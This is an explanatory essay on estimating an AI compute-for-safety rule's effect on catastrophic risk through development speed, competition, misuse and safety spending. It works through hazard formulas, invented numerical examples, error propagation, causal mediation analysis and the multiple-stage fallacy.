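# Estimating what an AI policy does to catastrophic risk through its effects on speed, competition, misuse and safety spending

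## The two ways of estimating a policy's effect, and the four channels

Many proposals for regulating artificial intelligence aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe, and comparing them requires estimating how much each would lower it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. No AI system has yet caused harm on this scale, so forecasters have to rely on judgment rather than a record of past cases. They can estimate a policy's overall effect on the risk directly, as a single number. Alternatively, they can estimate its effects on the speed of AI development, competition between developers, misuse and spending on safety, and then calculate the change in risk from those estimates.

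A convenient test case is a proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The US government would require frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems, to devote a minimum share of their computing power ("compute") to safety research. The minimum might start at 5 percent and rise to 25 percent once regulators had seen it work. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, because most projects do some of both. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of nearly everything they ran on the reserved compute. A company that used it to improve its own products would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors.

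### One question or eight

A holistic estimate of this rule is a single number, the percentage points by which the rule would raise or lower the probability of an AI catastrophe before, say, 2050. The AI Futures Project gives such an estimate for a stricter measure, a legal ceiling on the risk that each company may run per month. As an example, it supposes that development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that the ceiling would reduce this to around 40 percent. A forecaster working in parts would instead answer questions like these.

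| Channel | What would the rule change? | What would that do to risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Development speed | By how many months would it delay the first AI that fully automates software engineering? | How much does a month of delay raise or lower the probability of catastrophe? |
| Competition | How many developers would be near the frontier in 2030, and how far ahead would the leader be? | How much does one more rival, or one month less of lead, change the probability? |
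| Misuse | Who could obtain an AI system able to help build a biological weapon? | How much likelier does an attack become as that group grows? |
| Safety investment | What share of compute would go to safety research? | How much does another percentage point lower the danger? |

The quantities in the middle column are intermediate variables, which the policy changes and an observer could measure long before anyone learned whether a catastrophe would happen. Each answer in the right-hand column is a link, an assumed relation between a change in an intermediate variable and a change in risk. A channel is the whole route from the policy to the risk. The formula or simulation that combines the eight answers into a probability is the risk model. The term has no settled meaning, as Chin notes, and people in AI risk management often use it for a step-by-step account of how harm could come about,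 without numbers. Such an account can guide a calculation, but a forecaster who wants a probability still needs a formula or simulation.

Both methods compare the world with the policy to a baseline, the world without it. The baseline may differ from the present, because a company may raise its safety spending without the policy. A legal minimum below the level it would have reached anyway changes nothing. Current spending also has to be measured against the same total as the minimum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic put safety work at about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of that month. That may not meet the proposed 5 percent minimum, which applies to all of a company's compute, including what serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean,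 2026) proposes that companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute, and gives a sample with illustrative numbers: 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for other research such as safety, 19 percent for customers, and the remainder for misuse filters and idle machines. The 4 percent is about 6 percent of research compute, but it falls short of a minimum of 5 percent of total compute.

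A conditional estimate is an estimate of one thing assuming another is true, such as the probability of catastrophe given that Congress passes the rule. Subtracting the estimate for the baseline from the estimate for the policy gives the policy's effect only if the two imagined worlds differ in nothing else. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, the most demanding of five plans, and at 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The 68-point gap reflects more than Plan A's measures, because people in a world whose governments would adopt Plan A would already be more worried and probably more careful. Estimates for the compute rule have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a Congress willing to pass it would probably be doing other things about AI too.

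### Development speed

Forecasters measure speed as the number of months until AI reaches a named capability. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when a company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Outsiders can also track the pace at a single company. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

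The usual argument for delaying AI is that it gives safety researchers more time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rough guess that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on making AI pursue the goals people intend lowers that chance by about one percentage point. But delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect against. Asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies might add up to 8 percent over the century, close to the 10 percent that the philosopher Toby Ord gives for AI. If those technologies arrive during the delay, waiting could raise total risk.

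Delay can also let a less careful rival catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months of raw capability, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. On those estimates, the US would still be ahead after a six-month pause but not after a two-year one. However, the group also thinks slower development could widen the lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, if American companies spent the time making their models harder to steal. The benefit of delay also depends on when it comes. Holding capability research to a fixed share of compute adds most of its time at low levels of capability, when the group thinks extra time does the least good.

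### Competition

Competition can be measured by the number of frontier actors, meaning companies or states able to build systems near the current most capable level, and by the leader's margin in months over the next developer. Models of AI races suggest that more rivals make a race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier results that a large prize for arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be cautious, and that a fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would make them less likely to cooperate on safety research and more inclined to secrecy.

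On this reasoning, merging all American developers into one project should lower risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers such a project under the US government, recommends that the project keep the option of turning away from rapid development if the evidence shows that it cannot proceed safely. A lone developer could do so without losing ground to a domestic competitor. But whoever controlled the project would hold the most powerful technology in the country, with no domestic rival strong enough to check them, and a flaw in the project's single approach to safety would affect every system it built. A government might also set up the project to beat another state, in which case there would be fewer actors but they would race harder.

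It is no easier to tell whether a wider margin between developers raises or lowers risk. A leader far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, but the developer behind it may decide that it must be less cautious to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind were driven toward unsafe development. Unsafe choices earned more immediately and moved a player ahead faster, but they raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so the experiment may understate the temptation to choose unsafe development.

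### Misuse

For misuse, the intermediate variable is the set of people who can obtain a particular dangerous capability. A system that finds serious flaws in software might be open to anyone with a credit card, only to customers the developer has screened, or only to the developer's own staff. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the potential for misuse depends on the safeguards that developers install and how they test them, so two systems with the same number of users can carry very different risks.

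Restricting access to a model may reduce the danger from biological weapons, but the effect on software security is harder to judge. Current models can find critical vulnerabilities on a large scale, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that defenders can use this ability to secure the systems that attackers threaten. If a developer withholds the model, both attackers and the people who protect hospitals and the power grid lose a tool. The net effect depends on which side would have used it faster and on what attackers do next. Some will switch to a freely downloadable model whose safeguards they can remove, while a cautious hospital may not switch.

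### Safety investment

The last channel is the share of money or compute that developers spend on safety. Published targets for this share differ widely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, and a call by Bengio and colleagues to devote at least a third of AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A forecaster cannot compare these figures directly with each other or with a 25 percent minimum on all compute, because each is a share of something different.

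More safety research should lower the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. How much depends on safety productivity, the reduction that a given amount of research achieves. But extra spending labelled as safety could also raise the risk. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot draw a crisp line between capability work and the rest, and genuine safety research sometimes makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent minimum would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capability research. A company might also relabel some of its ordinary work as safety research. Or it might treat meeting the minimum as proof of safety, and release a system it would otherwise have held back.

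### How the channels affect one another

The compute for extra safety research has to come from somewhere, and the source determines whether the rule slows development at all. If it comes from customers, Gan observes, every new capability arrives on its old date. If it comes from capability research, the dates slip. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula with which a forecaster can estimate by how much:

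progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

As an illustration only, Larsen and Dean's sample company could raise safety research from 4 to 25 percent of its compute by cutting capability research from 64 to 43 percent. With the same research labour, the pace of progress would fall to (43/64)^0.45, or about 84 percent of what it was, and a year's progress would take a little over 14 months. The company could not take all 21 points from serving customers instead, because that uses only 19 percent of its compute. Safety measures at real companies already draw on the same pool. New monitoring at OpenAI added a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

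Delay lowers the hazard mainly by giving safety researchers more time to learn, so a forecaster who credits that learning to both delay and safety research counts it twice. A leader that slows down also loses some of its lead unless its rivals slow down too, which is presumably why Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware reports, would pause only if other companies at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Over a longer delay, computer hardware gets cheaper, so more organisations can afford to build advanced systems and the number of frontier actors grows.

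The compute rule's publication requirement affects two more channels. When published safety work also advances capability, followers get the advance without developing it themselves, which shrinks the leader's margin. People outside the industry can read the same code. Some policies are designed to affect several channels. The think tank IFP defines pacing as moving resources away from risky automated AI research and toward either wider use of AI or safer research, so a pacing policy could change speed, access and safety investment together.

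### The promised gain and the feared cost

Working in parts lets other people inspect the reasons for an estimate. Someone who doubts an overall estimate, such as that a ceiling on monthly risk would bring the chance of takeover down to 40 percent, can say little more than that the figure looks too low. A critic of the 2022 paper on timelines might instead think that a year of safety research removes far less than one percentage point of risk, and can work out how low that number must be for delay to become harmful on the paper's own terms. If the 8 percent risk from other new technologies is spread evenly over the century, it comes to 0.08 points a year, so research would have to remove less than that.

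Forecasters can also check some of the parts within a year or two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company publishes. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". If a forecaster predicts that the rule will raise the safety share to 25 percent and it reaches only 9 percent, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong.

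A decomposed estimate has more places to go wrong than a holistic one, because any of its eight answers could be wrong, and so could the formula that combines them. The forecaster usually has to get the answers by elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from people. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent and much-publicised failure. This bias can distort a holistic estimate too, but in a decomposed one it may push several answers in the same direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a best guess and a confidence interval on each quantity, and notes that the intervals express an expert's uncertainty only within the bounds of the model. If the model leaves out a route to catastrophe, the final probability can be badly wrong even when every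 interval is narrow.

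## Combining the estimates, and how errors add up

A forecaster who has answered the eight questions still needs a formula to turn the answers into a probability. The simplest formula starts from the monthly hazard, h. Humanity gets through one month without a catastrophe with probability 1 − h, and through n of them with probability (1 − h)^n, which for small h is very close to exp(−nh). The quantity nh is the cumulative hazard, H. When the hazard varies from month to month, H is the sum of the monthly values. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then

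P = 1 − exp(−H)

A hazard of 0.001 a month lasting 250 months, for example, gives H = 0.25 and P = 22.1 percent.

Hazards from different sources add. Let a be the monthly hazard from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and b the monthly hazard from misuse. The chance of escaping both in one month is (1 − a)(1 − b), or 1 − a − b + ab, and ab is negligible when a and b are small. Probabilities over a long period do not add this way. A cumulative hazard of 0.20 alone gives an 18.1 percent risk, and one of 0.05 alone gives 4.9 percent. Their sum, 23.0 percent, is higher than the combined risk because it double-counts the futures in which both catastrophes would have occurred.

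A policy enters the formula by multiplying the hazards. Each channel gets a multiplier for each hazard it affects, below 1 if it lowers the hazard and above 1 if it raises it:

P(policy) = 1 − exp(−(H₁ × its multipliers + H₂ × its multipliers + …))

Some dangers build up with every month that a risky system exists, and others come with each new step in capability. This difference affects the size of H and the delay multiplier, but not the formula.

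### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers throughout. In the baseline, the cumulative hazard to 2050 is 0.20 from misalignment and 0.05 from misuse, which makes the risk 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22.1 percent. A policy resembling the compute rule then has these effects:

| Channel | What the policy changes | Assumed link | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development speed | Delays dangerous systems by 12 months | Misalignment hazard halves with every 24 months of preparation | 0.71 |
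| Competition | Costs the leader 3 months of its lead | Each month lost adds 5 percent to misalignment hazard | 1.15 |
| Safety investment | Doubles safety research | Each doubling cuts misalignment hazard by 13 percent | 0.87 |
| Misuse | Cuts the number of people with access by a fifth | Misuse hazard is proportional to that number | 0.80 |

The misalignment hazard becomes 0.20 × 0.71 × 1.15 × 0.87 = 0.142, and the misuse hazard becomes 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The total is 0.182, so the risk under the policy is 1 − exp(−0.182), or about 16.6 percent. The policy lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points, about a quarter of the baseline. Most of that reduction comes from the delay. The rival's gain and the extra safety research nearly cancel out, since 1.15 × 0.87 is about 1.00.

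The policy keeps total hazard below its baseline of 0.25 as long as the product of the three misalignment multipliers is below 1.05. With the other two unchanged, the competition multiplier would have to reach 1.70 before the policy raised total hazard. Each lost month of lead would then have to add about 23 percent to the misalignment hazard, rather than 5 percent.

### How errors in the multipliers build up

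All of these multipliers are guesses, and the standard deviation of each one's logarithm is a convenient measure of its error. If the errors follow a normal curve on the log scale, a log standard deviation of 0.3 means the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 1.35 of the best guess, because exp(0.3) is 1.35. For the delay multiplier, that range is 0.53 to 0.96. Suppose that each misalignment multiplier has a normally distributed log error of this size, and that each best guess is a median, as likely to be too high as too low.

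Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln 0.71 + ln 1.15 + ln 0.87 = −0.3425 + 0.1398 − 0.1393 = −0.342

The policy raises the misalignment hazard if the true sum is above zero. When errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √(3 × 0.3²), or 0.52. Zero is therefore 0.342 / 0.52 = 0.66 standard deviations above the best guess, and a normal variable falls at least that far above its mean about one time in four. A forecaster whose best guess is that the policy cuts the misalignment hazard by 29 percent should therefore give about a one-in-four chance that it raises the hazard.

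If the errors are correlated at 0.5, each of the three pairs of multipliers adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.3² to the variance. The variance doubles from 0.27 to 0.54, the standard deviation rises to 0.73, and zero is 0.47 standard deviations from the central estimate. The chance that the policy raises the misalignment hazard rises to 32 percent. The cut in misuse offsets some of that risk. If the misuse multiplier is exactly right, the chance that the policy raises total risk is 23 percent with independent errors and 30 percent with correlated ones.

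Errors are likely to be correlated in this way when one person supplies all the numbers. Someone who overestimates how quickly safety research pays off will set the multipliers for both delay and safety spending too low. Other errors partly offset each other. If the delay turns out longer than expected, safety researchers gain more time but the rival also gains more ground, so the delay multiplier was too high and the competition multiplier too low. With a correlation of −0.5 between those two errors and none between the others, the chance that the policy raises the misalignment hazard falls to about one in five.

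The combined misalignment multiplier can also be estimated directly, as a single number. If the three component errors are independent and equal in size, multiplying the component estimates is more accurate only when each component's log standard deviation is less than 1/√3, or 58 percent, of the direct estimate's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 41 percent. The separate questions therefore have to be substantially easier to answer accurately than the overall question. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* makes this kind of comparison in general form, expressing the random error of a decomposed estimate in terms of the characteristics of its components.

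### Errors that cancel

The baseline hazard enters the calculation both with and without the policy, so an error in it matters much less. If the true misalignment hazard is 0.40, twice the assumed value, the policy lowers the risk from 36.2 to 27.7 percent, a cut of 8.6 points, or 24 percent of the risk. If it is 0.02, a tenth of the assumed value, the policy lowers the risk from 6.8 to 5.3 percent, a cut of 1.5 points, or 22 percent. Both proportional cuts are close to the original 25 percent. Two forecasters who disagree twentyfold about the danger of misalignment can therefore agree that the policy helps and on roughly what fraction of the risk it removes. They will still disagree about how much the policy is worth, because that depends on the cut in percentage points. They may also rank policies differently if one policy works on misalignment and another on misuse.

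This cancellation happens only if the forecaster uses the same baseline for both worlds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecaster estimates the risk in each world separately, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 11 points, twice the effect the forecaster is trying to measure. If the errors are correlated at 0.95, because both estimates rest on the same beliefs about AI, that standard deviation falls to 2.5 points. Asking directly for the multiplier, instead of for two probabilities, removes the shared error.

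Errors in the multipliers do not cancel, because the multipliers appear only in the policy world. Mistakes about how the intermediate variables would have changed without the policy do not cancel either. For example, if developers would have doubled their safety research without the rule, the multiplier for safety investment is 1 rather than 0.87.

### Multiplying medians and multiplying distributions

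The 16.6 percent figure comes from multiplying best guesses. If those are medians, their product is the median of the combined multiplier, 0.71. The mean is higher because a multiplier cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, which gives its distribution a long tail on the harmful side. Under the assumptions above, the mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation of the product. The mean is therefore 0.81 with independent errors and 0.93 with errors correlated at 0.5.

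To get the probability of catastrophe, a forecaster has to average the risk over the whole distribution, including the harmful tail. In the invented example, with the misuse multiplier still held fixed, the average risk under the policy is 18.0 percent if the errors are independent and 19.4 percent if they are correlated. The expected benefit falls from 5.5 percentage points to 4.1 with independent errors and 2.7 with correlated ones. About half of the apparent benefit disappears in the correlated case, even though the best guesses haven't changed. In that case, the policy has a 5 percent chance of multiplying the misalignment hazard by 2.4 or more, and those outcomes raise the average considerably.

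The correction depends on what the experts meant by a best guess. If they gave means and the errors are independent, the product of the means is already the mean of the product, so applying the exponential factor would count the tail twice. An elicitation therefore has to specify which kind of best guess experts should give. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, pointed out that the number of parts and the way an analyst recombines them can both affect the result significantly, and gave examples in which poor choices led to large inaccuracies.

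### Omitted channels and double counting

Leaving something out of the risk model matters mainly if the policy affects it. Suppose the forecaster omitted a hazard of 0.10 that the policy doesn't affect. Including it would raise the estimated risk from 22.1 to 29.5 percent without the policy and from 16.6 to 24.6 percent with it, but the difference between them would only fall from 5.5 points to 4.9. Omitting a way that the policy changes risk can cause a much larger error in the estimate. A plausible example is the help that the compute rule's publication requirement gives to followers. If an effect like that multiplied the misalignment hazard by 1.48, it would cancel the policy's entire benefit.

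Double counting makes a policy look better or worse than it is. In the example, the link for delay halves the misalignment hazard with every 24 months of preparation. Whoever estimated that rate may have assumed that safety research would grow in the meantime, as it would under the rule. If so, the multiplier of 0.71 already includes the benefit of the extra research, and multiplying by 0.87 counts it again. Counting it only once puts the risk under the policy at 18.4 percent and reduces the estimated benefit by about a third, from 5.5 points to 3.7.

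A forecaster can avoid this by answering the questions in order, taking the earlier answers as given. The first question is how much a 12-month delay changes the hazard if safety research keeps its baseline share of compute. The second is how much doubling that share changes the hazard, given that the delay has happened. This procedure assumes that the total effect divides cleanly into a part due to delay and a part due to safety research, which is not always true.

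### When a total effect can be split among channels

Statisticians have studied this problem as causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. The modern definitions owe much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) begins with a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely, so its direct and indirect effects oppose each other. Similarly, the compute rule's delay lowers the misalignment hazard, while the resulting loss of lead raises it.

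Write R(p, q) for the risk when p shows whether the policy is in force and q shows whether the intermediate variable takes the value it would have with the policy (1) or without it (0). With the leader's margin over its rival as the intermediate variable, Pearl's definitions become:

Total effect = R(1, 1) − R(0, 0)

Natural direct effect = R(1, 0) − R(0, 0)

Natural indirect effect = R(0, 1) − R(0, 0)

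The direct effect is the change in risk the policy would cause if the leader kept its margin. The indirect effect is the change that losing the margin would cause without the rest of the policy. In the invented example, risk is 22.1 percent without the policy, R(0, 0), and 16.6 percent with it, R(1, 1). Removing only the competition multiplier from the policy gives R(1, 0), which is 15.1 percent, and applying only that multiplier gives R(0, 1), which is 24.4 percent. The direct effect is therefore −7.0 points and the indirect effect is +2.3. These sum to −4.7 points, but the total effect is −5.5.

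The direct and indirect effects don't sum to the total effect because losing the lead raises the risk by 2.3 points when the misalignment hazard is at its baseline level, but by only 1.6 points once delay and safety research have lowered that hazard. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is giving the leader its margin back while the policy is in force. Its indirect effect is −1.6 points, so the total is −7.0 + 1.6, or −5.5 after allowing for rounding in the inputs. The direct and indirect effects are sure to add up to the total only in linear models, where a change and its reverse have equal and opposite effects.

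In extreme cases, an effect occurs only when both paths operate together. Pearl imagines a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug cures the patient, but its direct effect is zero because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero. A policy could work in this way if new safety techniques took both extra compute and an extra year to develop. Neither delay nor spending alone would change the hazard, so a forecaster who estimated the two multipliers separately would put both at 1 and conclude that the policy did nothing. For this reason, Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, warns that outside linear models, multiplying one effect by another needs a justification.

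The more channels there are, the more ways there are to divide the total. For two intermediate variables, the first of which can affect the second, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, count four paths from cause to outcome: through neither variable, through the first alone, through the second alone, and through both in turn. Each path's effect has eight versions, depending on how the other three paths are set, and exactly 24 combinations of these versions add up to the total. With a single intermediate variable, there are two possible splits, which differ in whether they count the interaction as part of the direct or the indirect effect. Daniel and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat arbitrary. Two analysts who report that delay accounts for different shares of a policy's benefit may therefore agree about every fact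 and have chosen different splits.

Another difficulty arises when one channel feeds another. Delay affects the risk through safety research and by other routes, such as longer exposure to other dangers. Isolating the effect through safety research requires imagining a world in which the delay has happened for safety researchers but not in any other respect. Delay then has to take two contradictory values at once, and statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis (2018)* gives the exact condition, due to Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. If every variable in the causal diagram is observed, an analyst can use data to determine the effect along a chosen set of paths if and only if those paths have no recanting witness.

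*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests a recent substitute that replaces the contradictory value with a random draw from the variable's distribution. The substitute can be determined from data, but it may be a poor guide to the original quantity. In simulations covering 320 settings, with non-linear relations and effects that differed in sign between individuals, the substitute and the original had opposite signs for a path's effect in 5 to 43 percent of cases, and they differed on which path mattered more in 15 to 56 percent. An analyst who used the substitute to decide which channel to fund could easily choose the wrong one.

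Forecasters can avoid the contradiction by using a coarser split. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* divides the total effect into three parts: the direct effect, everything that passes through the first variable, and whatever passes through the second but not the first. If delay is the first variable, all the learning that the delay makes possible counts toward delay, and safety spending gets credit only for what it adds. This ordering prevents double counting, and the three parts add up to the total. Estimating them from data still requires that no unobserved factor affects both the intermediate variables and the outcome. Political alarm about AI could well be such a factor, since it might make both a delay and more careful developers more likely.

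Le and colleagues also show that the substitute and the original are equal in a linear model without interaction between the two intermediate variables, and in a log-linear one if the analyst measures effects as ratios. The misalignment part of the risk model is log-linear, so losing the lead multiplies the misalignment hazard by 1.15 whether the forecaster counts it first or last, even though it adds 2.3 percentage points of risk in one order and 1.6 in the other. Reports of such a model should therefore state each channel's contribution as a multiplier on a hazard, and give percentage points only for the policy as a whole. This works only if the multipliers are independent. If safety research achieves more when there is more time, the product of separate multipliers is wrong on any scale, and the forecaster needs a joint estimate for the two.

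A government deciding whether to adopt the policy needs to know only its total effect. Splitting that effect into parts becomes useful when someone can redesign the policy. In Pearl's example, a firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor didn't react. Similarly, a government could consider pairing the compute rule with security measures that stop the rival from copying the leader's work. In the invented example, measures that fully preserved the lead would reduce the risk from 16.6 to 15.1 percent.

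### How many conditions to use

All the estimates so far are products, and each uncertain factor in a product adds to the error. Forecasters also use a decomposition based on averaging, in which they choose mutually exclusive conditions that cover every possibility, estimate the risk under each, and average the results, weighted by each condition's probability. Gomez, Rios and colleagues note in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) that decision analysts have long recommended this method and justify it with the law of total probability.

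Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk under the compute rule is 22 percent if a rival is within six months of the leader and 13 percent if not, and that the probability of a rival being that close is 0.4. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 13 = 16.6 percent. If each conditional estimate has an independent error of 5 points and the probability has an error of 0.1, the overall estimate has an error of only 3.8 points, because independent errors tend to offset each other. But if the errors in the two conditional estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the overall error is 4.8 points, almost as large as the error in each conditional estimate.

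Splitting a forecast into more conditions does not always improve it. The operations researchers Sigrún Andradóttir and Vicki Bier studied this in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997). Earlier analyses had assumed that the separate estimates stay equally good however many conditions there are. Andradóttir and Bier reject that assumption as unreasonable, and for some quantities mathematically impossible. For instance, the probabilities of the conditions must sum to one, so they shrink as the forecaster adds more conditions. Andradóttir and Bier modelled how the quality of the estimates might change instead, mostly for small numbers of conditions. They found that, depending on the case, decomposition is never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or helpful only near a particular number of conditions.

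A calculation simpler than their models shows how all three can occur. If n conditions are equally likely, their probabilities are known exactly, and each conditional estimate has an independent error of size s, then the average has an error of s/√n. Replacing one direct estimate with two conditional ones therefore reduces the error if s grows by less than 41 percent, and replacing it with four does so if s less than doubles. When the conditions are familiar, s may hardly grow, so adding more conditions keeps reducing the error. When they are strange, such as a world with three frontier developers, a Chinese lead and a recent accident, s may grow so fast that even the first split increases the error. If the first few conditions are easy to imagine and later ones are not, the error is smallest at some number in between.

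The choice of conditions matters as well as their number. Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modelled how a condition affects both the average outcome and the uncertainty that remains once it is known. When forecasters can estimate the probabilities of the conditions reasonably well, the results closely resemble those for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides the population into groups that differ from one another but have similar members. For AI policy, this suggests conditioning on facts that would change the estimated risk a great deal and leave little uncertainty about the outcome. How close the rival is may be such a fact, but which party controls Congress in 2035 probably isn't.

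That advice depends on knowing the probabilities of the conditions. In the example above, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a close rival shifts the result by only 0.9 points, because the two conditional risks are 9 points apart. If they were 60 points apart, the same error would shift it by 6 points, more than the error in either conditional estimate. So a very informative condition is a poor choice when nobody can say how likely it is.

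### The multiple-stage objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general objection to chains of conditional probabilities. He argues that people who list the stages leading to an outcome, assign each a probability and multiply them tend to get a number that is far too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance and arrived at about 2 percent overall. Once Trump had passed four of the six, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the rest, while prediction markets put the chance at 74 percent.

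Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for the low estimates people get when they multiply the probabilities of many stages. They use each stage's probability as it looks today instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. They overlook routes to the outcome that skip some stages. They also avoid extreme probabilities, giving 70 percent to a stage that should get 95, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look improbable.

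Treating the stages as independent can produce a large error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six stages all depend on one hidden fact. Half the time conditions are favourable and each stage has a 90 percent chance of happening, and half the time they are unfavourable and each has a 10 percent chance. Judged from the start, each stage has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 26.6 percent. It is higher because passing the first stage is strong evidence that conditions are favourable, which raises the probability of the second stage to 82 percent and of each later one to about 90. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know to condition on the earlier stages rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing one.

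He also singled out the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that every probability in the chain was already conditional on the earlier steps. Kaufman saw only one main route to revival and put the chance of the best alternative below 0.1 percent. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone made failure 75 percent likely, but said he had since corrected this. He also conceded that it is very hard to fully imagine a world in which several unlikely things have gone right, and that this is a real reason to trust such estimates less.

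A comment on Yudkowsky's post shows how hard it is to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. By Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3 percent chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and such an industry would improve the odds of nearly every later step. The commenter doubted that anyone could fully adjust some thirty probabilities for explanations of that kind.

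Kaufman defends the method by arguing that businesses routinely estimate the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and do much better that way than by guessing the final figure. That is good evidence for the method when every step has a track record, but weaker evidence when some steps have never occurred, as is true of several steps in an AI catastrophe. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in a large forecasting tournament used the technique all the time. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* judges the evidence for and against multiplying probabilities in yes-or-no forecasts to be weak, because most experiments on estimating in parts tested something else.

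The original objection does not directly apply to the risk model in the worked example, because its multipliers are not probabilities and can exceed 1, so a longer list does not have to push the product toward zero. But the bias toward moderate numbers can still distort the result. An advocate who lists ten beneficial channels with a multiplier of 0.9 each will find that the policy removes 65 percent of the hazard, and an opponent who lists ten harmful ones at 1.1 each will find that it multiplies the hazard by 2.6, even though no single multiplier looks extreme. It helps to check the product against a direct judgment of the policy's overall effect, and to merge channels whose multipliers are too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

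Adding hazards can produce the opposite error. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many separate ways for something to happen can inflate its probability, just as listing many necessary steps can deflate it. Ten minor routes to catastrophe, each with an invented cumulative hazard of 0.02, add up to 0.20, as much as the whole misalignment hazard in the example. Most of that total could come from a forecaster listing many routes and being reluctant to give any of them a number as small as 0.002. The exaggerated baseline would not change the sign of the policy's effect if the policy did not affect those routes, but it would inflate the benefit if the forecaster also assumed that the policy closed half of them.

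## Laboratory experiments on estimating in parts

The arithmetic in the last section shows that estimating in parts helps only if people can judge the parts substantially better than the whole. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this, mostly with quantities listed in almanacs. One group estimates the quantity directly. Another group estimates several components, which the experimenter combines into an answer.

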